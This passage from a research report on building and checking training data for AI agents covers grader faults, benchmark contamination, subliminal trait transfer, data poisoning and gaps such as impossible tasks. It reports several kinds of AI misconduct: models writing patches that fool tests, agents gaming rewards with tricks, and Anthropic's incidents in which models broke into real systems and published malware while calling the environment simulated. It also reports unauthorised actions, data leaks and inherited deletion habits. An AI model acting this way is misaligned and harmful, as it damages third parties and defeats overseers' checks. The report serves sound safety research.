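| Rajan | Two sets of coding examples | 6.9% and 5.4% of examples | Not measured |
| *Veritas* | 146 Tau²-Bench tasks | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, 23 accept doing nothing | None found |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 150 failed attempts on computers | Not measured | 15.3% of attempts |
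| *FrontierPhysics* | 168 attempts at physics research | Not reported | Nine attempts |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because some count tasks and others count attempts, but they show that coding tests and database comparisons tend to fail in different ways. Coding tests often require details the agent couldn't have known, while a database comparison passes any attempt that leaves the right records.

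### Checking a task before training on it

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task. A coding agent might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the repository. One founder said that closing these loopholes takes "many many iterations". The checks that prevent cheating also catch accidental grading errors. How rewards for cheating change a model is a separate problem.

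The usual starting point is a reference solution, which shows that a correct attempt can pass. It shows little else. Every SWE-Gym task had a reference fix that passed its tests, and more than half of the tasks still rejected other good fixes. The *Veritas* method adds attempts that ought to pass or fail for known reasons. For the lamp refund, a small set might look like this:

| Trial attempt | Correct verdict |
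|---|---|
| Refund $64 with a reason code and tell the customer | Pass |
| The same, with an extra look-up of the order | Pass |
| Do nothing | Fail |
| Refund $63 and tell the customer | Fail |
| Refund $64 but tell the customer it was $46 | Fail |

A grader that compares only databases gets the last one wrong.

In blind solving, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the reference solution. One of Barber and Denain's founders wouldn't trust a task with a 0% pass rate unless somebody had solved it this way. Blind solving also helps expose unclear rules. Dana's case had two possible delivery dates, so another clerk might have refunded only the delivery fee. The builder would then know to rewrite the rule before an agent trained on it.

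*CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of simulated office workdays, tests its tasks in several of these ways. A reference run must pass, deliberately wrong variants must fail, an agent tries to find faults in each task, two reviewers read it, and professionals attempt the work. Working alone, the professionals met only 39.6% of the grading checks. They explained 286 of their misses and thought they would, or probably would, have met 204 of those checks in their own jobs. The other 82 checks are worth reviewing, because each may require something the job doesn't.

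Testing whether a grader can be fooled requires a capable model. Rajan asked language models to write patches that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without properly solving them. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. The model now in training may therefore be able to fool tests that an older model couldn't. The models' claims to have fooled the tests also need checking, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of the patches it presented as tricks were the correct fix.

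Models are also unreliable at repairing the tests. In Rajan's experiment, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution is an easy way to catch these faulty tests.

Some faults appear only after training starts, so developers also need to read surprising successes, such as a weak model solving a task that strong ones fail, a jump in the pass rate between two updates, or an agent issuing the right refund without opening the rules. Disagreement between graders is another useful sign. For *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a person reviewed 120 attempts, oversampling those on which a model judge and the program's checks disagreed. The review exposed eight tasks with a wrong or unnecessary check, including one that accepted joining a meeting without its passcode.

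Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the hard part of quality control is management: finding supervisors, keeping contractors motivated and confirming that they checked what they submitted. Repairing the tasks can be fairly quick. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task.

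## Faulty, contaminated and tampered examples

Even when a good grader confirms that an attempt succeeded, the trace may contain bad steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student model to imitate the whole trace, so the model learns the bad steps as readily as the good ones.

### Wrong steps in successful traces

Suppose the teacher model handles the lamp refund like this:

| Step | What the teacher does | Fault |
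|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 4417 | None |
| 2 | Looks up order 4471 | Opens another customer's record for no reason |
| 3 | Reasons that the lamp came five days late, then refunds the full $64 | Five days late would earn only the delivery fee |
| 4 | Tells the customer that $64 is on its way and that the carrier has apologised | No tool returned an apology |

The database ends with a single $64 refund on order 4417, so a grader that compares databases passes the trace. Training a student model on it would reinforce opening strangers' records, acting against its own reasoning and making things up.

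Faulty steps can be very common even in successful attempts. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's computer-use model attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o judged about 63% of the attempts successful. o4-mini then scored each step from 0 to 10, and fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts scored above 5. A student model trained on 97,000 steps from successful attempts completed 29.9% of test tasks across ten websites, compared with 39.6% when it was trained on only the 46,000 steps that scored above 5.

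Many of the low-scoring steps weren't really errors. The scoring model compared each step with three alternatives and marked it down if one was clearly better, so scrolling lost points when the answer was already on screen. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a narrower standard to software tasks and reports that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes in 20 failed traces checked by hand. By these counts, failed traces appear to have a smaller share of mistakes than successful ones, which mostly shows how much the numbers depend on what counts as a mistake.

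He and colleagues mask the bad steps, much as the OpenCUA researchers did with human mistakes:

L(π) = −Σₜ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where mₜ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, uses the same principle. *Iris* (2026), a report on two search agents, describes a more cautious version. A judge looks for redundant searches, invented tool names and reasoning that doesn't match the action, but it can mask no more than 10% of the turns in a trace, because a search that looks wasteful may be sensible exploration.

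Simpler filters miss more faulty steps. *daVinci-Env* (2026) masked steps that led to an error message. That rule would catch a refund call without a reason code, but not the needless look-up of order 4471, which ran without error. *WebWatcher* (2025) used GPT-4o to check every step for invented content, contradictions and unjustified tool calls, and discarded any trace that failed. It also discarded traces with fewer than three tool calls, to avoid trivial examples. This minimum can undermine the other checks, because a needless look-up can bring a short trace up to three calls.

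Some filters also check how the agent reached the result. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) excludes successful traces in which the agent used leaked answers, changed internal state without authorization or bypassed the prescribed interface. Failed attempts can stay if they contain useful diagnosis and recovery.

Invented tool results are harder to spot because everything after them may be consistent with them. If a language model simulates the order database and produces a made-up delivery date, the refund that follows can look correct. Zeng and colleagues expected errors to remain in their rebuilt traces even with the real file contents in place, so they chose continued pre-training, which they consider more tolerant of noise than fine-tuning. Where a saved copy of the environment exists, the best check is to rerun the recorded calls and compare the results.

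### Test tasks in the training data

A developer usually judges a set of traces by how much it raises a benchmark score. If the training data contain the benchmark's own tasks or solutions, part of the gain may be memory. Suppose 20% of the tasks have leaked, and the agent solves 90% of those but only 50% of comparable new ones. It scores 58% instead of 50%. The inflation is

c(q − p)

where c is the leaked share, q is the success rate on leaked tasks and p is the rate the agent would have achieved on them without the leak.

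*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how contamination affected scores on science and mathematics questions. A model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, averaged 53.3%.

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their tasks often come from public repositories, which developers also use for training. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task's wording in some cases. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that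 the task didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

This affects many of the training results described earlier, which use SWE-bench Verified. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer than relying on their scores, because both versions start with what the original model had memorised. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new traces or pull requests contain more of the benchmark's answers.

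*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the scores of the top ten entries on each benchmark. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative falls, so an 11.8% drop would take a score of 70% to about 62%. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten entries lost more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter ones. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on the hard tasks, where a high score is most impressive.

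More recent models show stronger signs of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have had no post-training, by letting them keep writing after they answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, none of which were in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Giving no credit for leaked items lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. This correction is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

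The same researchers tested agents on tasks that included writing a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, where hidden tests checked the range of each voice. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges, although the task didn't give any. While it was solving 63 command-line tasks, its output included apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some of the rules may be good guesses.

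Each way of detecting overlap leaves something out:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task IDs | Direct copies from the same collection | The same task under another name |
| Matching runs of words | Copied descriptions or code | Rewritten versions |
| Matching repositories | Familiarity with the tested software | Benchmark text used to generate tasks elsewhere |
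| Changing the task slightly | Answers tied to the original version | Leaks that also help with the new version |
| Asking the model to recall test items | Memorised items | Exposure that helped without leaving a recitable memory |

The screening in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) shows why task IDs are weak evidence. Its three source collections name tasks so differently from SWE-bench Verified that even identical tasks would have different IDs. Comparing repositories was more informative. Only one of the benchmark's 12 repositories appeared in the training data, and it contributed a different task from the one in the benchmark. *Tmax* (2026) compared its task descriptions with those in two versions of Terminal-Bench and found no shared runs of 13 tokens. Because it compared only descriptions, the check would have missed a copied solution.

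Using separate repositories doesn't guarantee that training data is free of benchmark material either. *ThunderSync* (2026) notes that the developers of SWE-smith, a training collection, had used a SWE-bench Verified problem statement as a style example when generating new tasks. ThunderSync's protocol compares IDs, sources and hashes (short fingerprints of a text), then requires inspection of possible rewrites. If one task turns out to derive from the benchmark, the protocol removes everything from the same source and includes the number of exclusions in the final record. This is the most thorough of these procedures, but it can't show what the base model or the teacher model was trained on earlier.

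The Iris team blocked pages that host benchmark questions and answers so that agents couldn't look up answers during a test. The block also applied when an agent supplied a page's address from memory.

### Traits inherited from the teacher

A trace can be correct at every step and still pass on something unwanted. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the set-up:

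1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. A student trains on the rest, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it becomes more likely to name cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. It mostly depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Suppose a change to the base model's weights gave the teacher its preference for cats. Under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights partly in the direction of that change, whatever the output is about. If the student started with different weights, there is no reason to expect the same shift to make it prefer cats.

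Later work found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When the teacher and student came from different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Choosing an unrelated teacher substantially reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

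The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they left out the standing instruction used in training. They found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small added set of weights and takes less compute. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, so LoRA isn't essential.

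Agents can inherit dangerous habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts. The teacher then generated 400 traces of safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers removed every trace that contained a deletion tool or any of 25 related word patterns, and trained a student model on the rest. They tested the student on tasks that could be completed by deletion or by a reversible action.

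| Model | First action is destructive, one-turn test | Something destroyed by the end, working tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The fairest comparison is with the student of the reversible teacher, because that teacher learned from the same tasks in the same format. Compared with that student, the inherited habit adds about 23 percentage points to the share of runs that end in destruction. The size of the effect is uncertain because three training runs gave one-turn rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. All the models also used LoRA.

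Reading the traces more carefully didn't help. A language model told to flag any hint of deletion removed one of the 1,200 traces, and the average one-turn rate afterwards was 41.8%. Dang and colleagues suspect that filtering may itself leave a signal, because the tasks missing from the data reflect the teacher's habits. Checking the surviving traces one by one wouldn't reveal this signal. But larger models also inherited the habit when the filter kept most of the traces, so the signal can't be the whole explanation.

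The most useful check is to test the behaviour of both teacher and student. The shop could give them cases where either closing a customer's account or asking Lee would be defensible, and see how often each model closes the account. Ordinary ability tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the deletion-prone student scored about as well as the original model. Students still usually complied at least 97% of the time when the instructions clearly forbade destruction.

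Researchers are also looking for inherited traits inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing one direction in the teacher's internal activity from the data stopped the trait from passing to the student, but a developer would have to know the trait to find that direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. This method would help a company that buys a finished agent, if it works for habits such as deletion as well as for simple preferences.

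### Deliberate tampering

Someone could also deliberately alter a shared trace collection, tool or environment, and a small change may be enough to affect how an agent behaves. Léo Boisvert and colleagues (2025) found that corrupting 2% of an agent's training traces could make it leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when a particular trigger appeared. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of language models by putting about 250 poisoned documents in their training data, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Adding more clean data is therefore not a dependable defence.

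Filtering may not remove deliberate tampering. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a preference hidden in chat data survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, even when another model rewrote every answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that rewriting does destroy the signal in the original subliminal-learning experiments, so a defence that works against accidental transfer may fail against an attacker. In *Phantom Transfer*, audits of the finished model sometimes exposed the tampering, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with checks of the dataset as a whole and records of where it came from.

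A provenance record lists the origin of each example and every change made to it. Publishers can also compute a dataset's hash and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files haven't changed since then.

A signature can't show that the files were sound to begin with. Traces from a teacher that tends to close accounts will still carry a valid signature, and so will files tampered with by an attacker who works for the publisher or has stolen its key. Signing a list of tools gives little protection when the tools are live services, because their owners can change what the tools return.

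A record of where each trace came from is most useful once somebody discovers a problem. If a carrier's tracking service returned false delivery dates for two weeks in March, the shop could find the traces that relied on those dates, remove them and train the agent again. Without the record, it would have to distrust the whole collection.

### What to record about agent data

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a data sheet describing its origin, contents and proper uses. Agent data need some extra entries, because a trace also depends on software and on the models that wrote and graded it. For the shop's refund traces, the sheet might look like this:

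| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 2,000 invented requests, half late deliveries and half damage claims, based on the shop's old tickets |
| Consent | Dana and six other clerks agreed to the use of their tickets; two refused, and the shop left theirs out |
| Tools and versions | The three shop tools, with a hash of their code, and the refund rules in force on 1 March |
| Generating model | The teacher's exact version, its base model and its standing orders |
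| Grader | A database comparison, then a named model that checks each step |
| Rejected share | 10% of late-delivery attempts and 90% of damage claims |
| Overlap with tests | Benchmarks checked, methods used and tasks removed |
| Known gaps | No phone calls and no cases with two possible delivery dates |

Published papers already contain parts of such a sheet. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which describes an agent for statistical testing, names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher and reports that 3,851 of its 4,611 traces passed the filters. He and colleagues give the release date of their teacher and name the models that graded tasks and steps. Huang and colleagues name the model that built their environments and the one that solved the tasks.

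The share of rejected examples should be listed separately for each type of task, as in the shop's sheet, because an overall figure would hide how many of the hard cases are missing.

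## Situations the data leave out

The data sheet for the shop's refund traces lists two gaps: phone calls, and cases with two possible delivery dates. A larger gap, which the sheet doesn't list, is the shortage of tasks the agent shouldn't complete. In nearly all the training data described so far, the task has a solution, the person asking is entitled to it, and the agent scores by finishing. A clerk also has to refuse some requests, pass some questions to Lee and abandon some jobs.

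### Why awkward cases are rare

Task builders have good reasons for removing most awkward cases. Reference solutions, minimum pass rates and filters that keep only successes select for tasks an agent can finish. The data also rarely include harmful requests. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, note that developers usually collect agent data under ordinary conditions, with nobody trying to misuse the agent.

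| Situation | Why task data rarely contain it |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | Task writers mostly invent honest customers |
| Impossible task | Builders discard tasks without a working solution |
| Unclear authority | Whoever writes to the agent is the customer |
| Irreversible action | The simulation starts afresh after every attempt |
| Interruption | An attempt usually runs until the agent finishes or reaches a limit |
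| A right moment to stop or ask | The grader gives credit for a completed task |

Most collections have few examples in which an agent asks a necessary question or makes no tool calls. Exceptions include Mock Worlds, which rewards agents for asking necessary questions, and TOUCAN, in which a third of the fine-tuning traces contain no tool calls.

Suppose the late lamp qualifies for a full refund, but the customer has closed the card she paid with, so the refund tool rejects every call on order 4417. The agent should explain this and pass the case to Lee. It could instead refund $64 on an older order that she paid for with another card. If the grader checks only that she received $64, and one of eight attempts uses this trick while the other seven explain the problem and pass the case to Lee, GRPO gives the trick an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. If no attempt uses the trick,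 all eight score zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

Suppose a shop receives an email from an unknown address asking for a refund on a lamp. The writer says her mother bought it, and she wants the money sent to her own card. She may well be telling the truth, but if she isn't, the shop can't recover the payment. A careful clerk would first write to the address on the order. In a simulated shop where the writer is always the customer, an agent that never checks scores as well as one that always does, and takes fewer steps.

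The usual scoring also makes guessing free. Let p be the probability that the writer is entitled to the money. If a correct payment scores 1 and everything else scores 0, paying has an expected score of p and asking has none, so the agent does best to pay however small p is. If a wrong payment scores −3 instead, the expected score for paying is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

and the agent does better to ask unless it is more than 75% sure.

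### Harmless training, harmful requests

Hahm and colleagues tested how training on harmless tasks affects a model's response to harmful ones. They fine-tuned three open models on web tasks. For coding tasks, they fine-tuned the same three models and two commercial ones. They then gave each model harmful tasks of the same kind.

| Model | Training | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
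|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. On the web test, Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Before training, it had left more than four-fifths of the harmful tasks unfinished without refusing them, apparently mostly because it was bad at using websites. The coding results are better evidence that training weakened refusal, because the refusal rate fell for all five models, though only slightly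 for GPT-4o-mini.

Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". After training, its responses to harmful tasks tended to start with an action instead. When Hahm and colleagues made the trained model start every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They got better results by having a language model propose 100 openings and choosing the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. On average, this raised the refusal rate by 68 percentage points on harmful web tasks and 45 on harmful coding tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than two points.

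Changing the opening can work because the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. After harmless fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the original model's probe still missed at most 3% of harmful requests when it read activity at the request, but a median of 39% at the last token before the response. The information seems to survive training but to have less influence when the model starts its answer.

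Training on harmless traces can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing requests. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 traces and tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to 15.5% after training on harmless traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with traces of the same tasks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% with a sample of ToolACE, a public collection. Another set of traces, which included harmful steps such as slowing down another program's work, raised the rate to 24.9%, and deleting those steps barely changed it. Dixit tested only one model and used a single prompt for each scenario, so the rates could be quite different with other models or prompts. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

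The damage from reinforcement learning can be harder to see. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions by searching. The trained models refused ordinary harmful requests about as well as the originals. But when a diagnostic test made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches was up to 69% lower. The reward favours queries that closely match the question, because these tend to find the answer, and the models apparently wrote the same kind of query when the question was harmful.

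Yang and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty to the reward whenever the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. The penalty restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, with 0.3% more computing and no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But to apply it, a developer has to know about the problem, which a standard refusal test would have missed.

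### Simulated customers are too helpful

Simulated shops also differ from real ones in ordinary, harmless cases. Generated databases tend to be small and tidy, without the conflicting dates in Dana's records, and simulated customers can be easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 Tau-Bench tasks and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

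| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers are more likely than real ones to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, when a person may write only that the lamp was late. They also politely try another way when the agent gets something wrong, instead of complaining as people do. Luo and colleagues mention that simulated users gradually start talking like assistants, and that they refer to things that don't exist in the environment. Telling the model to act more like a person doesn't necessarily help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, some habits became more human but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

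The customers and the grader often disagreed. Of the conversations that Tau-Bench marked as failures, customers rated 70.6% as successful, and they rated a third of those it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers may be wrong, since they can't see the shop's database, but an agent trained only on the database check gets no feedback on what annoyed them.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated customers and with people even when its results on individual tasks differ widely. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in five earlier attempts with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, the agent averaged 45.2%. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation,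 and only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%. Some of the improvement on the tasks it had always failed is probably due to chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

A developer who relied on one simulated customer would have no warning that the agent did worse with some people than with others. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people.

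### Mistakes without consequences

Mistakes in a simulated shop do no real harm, so training doesn't discourage them unless the grader checks for damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong record or writing to the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs overall and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous instructions. The model with the highest rate did this 4.7 times as often as the one with the lowest, though they completed a similar share of tasks.

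An agent may also learn that its surroundings are usually fake. Anthropic searched the reinforcement-learning data of its model Claude Mythos 5 for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by calling the environment simulated, and found them in about 0.025% of episodes. In one, the model noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then used the card anyway on the grounds that it was working in a sandbox.

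The model was right that it was in a sandbox, but it could learn to accept this as an excuse and then use the same excuse in a real system it has mistaken for a simulation.

### Four security tests on the open internet

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, not training runs. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a target to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They also weren't told which systems were in scope. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is normal for such tests.

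| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise led to the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
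| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered another party's machine and read one person's information |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It later decided it had trusted those descriptions too much. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs, found no other cases as severe. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate.

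The later assessment attributes the behavior to recklessness and what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. When Anthropic's researchers showed Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly said this of 1% of them. The gap was smaller for the internal model, 66% against 31%, in the period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

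The researchers then replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but the model attacked about as often as before. It abandoned its route for publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped it 90% of the time if given immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if given three turns earlier.

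Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company was real. Its reasoning already described the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. In the replays, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of cases. A business record showing that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden lowered the rate to 23%, and most of that access was harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

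The internal model mainly lacked a way to end a broken task. When the instructions offered a command for doing so without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up a total of eight times. Both models evidently had some tendency to stop, but the exercises had given them no working way to do it.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included planting malicious software, deceiving people and breaking into outside systems.

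The rates of bad behaviour are a poor guide to how often it would happen in normal use. Another model ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in practice. In all the harmful runs, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake in their reasoning, and in these tests it was. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, though Anthropic warns that the details of the set-up could affect the comparison too.

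### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training data. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of reinforcement-learning episodes for five models. In the most common form, 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. The rate didn't rise during training, so the rewards don't seem to have consistently reinforced this reasoning.

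The episodes in which Mythos 5 used simulation as an excuse are more suggestive. They occurred mostly in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model got no reward for admitting that a task was impossible, so it guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and made up data. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments. It also suspects that the behavior is linked to rewards for cheating, partly because of results from a model it deliberately trained on exploitable environments.

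Anthropic makes training environments that it calls alignment environments. In one type, it takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and another without them, and released the one without. Employees had found that version much more usable, and there were weak signs that the environments made the model lazy. The company now considers that choice a mistake.

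In a later experiment, researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, using more alignment environments. On 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that the environments reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, but weaker evidence about real systems, for which no comparable experiment exists.

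### Adding the missing cases

Even a few examples of stopping can make a large difference. SCOPE, a training method from Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, combines three kinds of trace: 2,199 of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes, and 81 in which it refuses. To make the second kind, software adds a hazard, such as a fake website or a malicious note, to an ordinary task that the agent can still complete safely. The score for a trace is

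R(x, τ) = C(τ) · ∏ₜ Sₜ

where C is the degree of completion, from 0 to 1, and Sₜ is 0 if the agent triggers the hazard at step t and 1 otherwise. One unsafe step therefore cancels the whole score, even if the agent repairs the damage later.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of data. They tested it on OSWorld and on OS-BLIND, which checks whether an agent avoids doing harm when innocent-looking instructions lead to a risky situation.

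| Training data | OSWorld success | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusal traces, 3% of the total, account for most of the improvement in safety. But OS-BLIND counts harm as avoided whether the agent finishes safely, refuses or fails, so the table doesn't show how often the agent refused tasks it could have done safely. The hazard traces seem to reduce these unnecessary refusals, since replacing them with more refusal traces lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points.

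Impossible tasks are fairly easy to make from existing ones. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method that removes the tools used in every successful attempt. In the shop, this would remove the refund tool. It might also remove the tool for reading the rules, but removing that tool alone wouldn't make the refund impossible, because an agent could still guess the amount. Someone should therefore check that the task can no longer be completed, or the grader will penalize agents that complete it.

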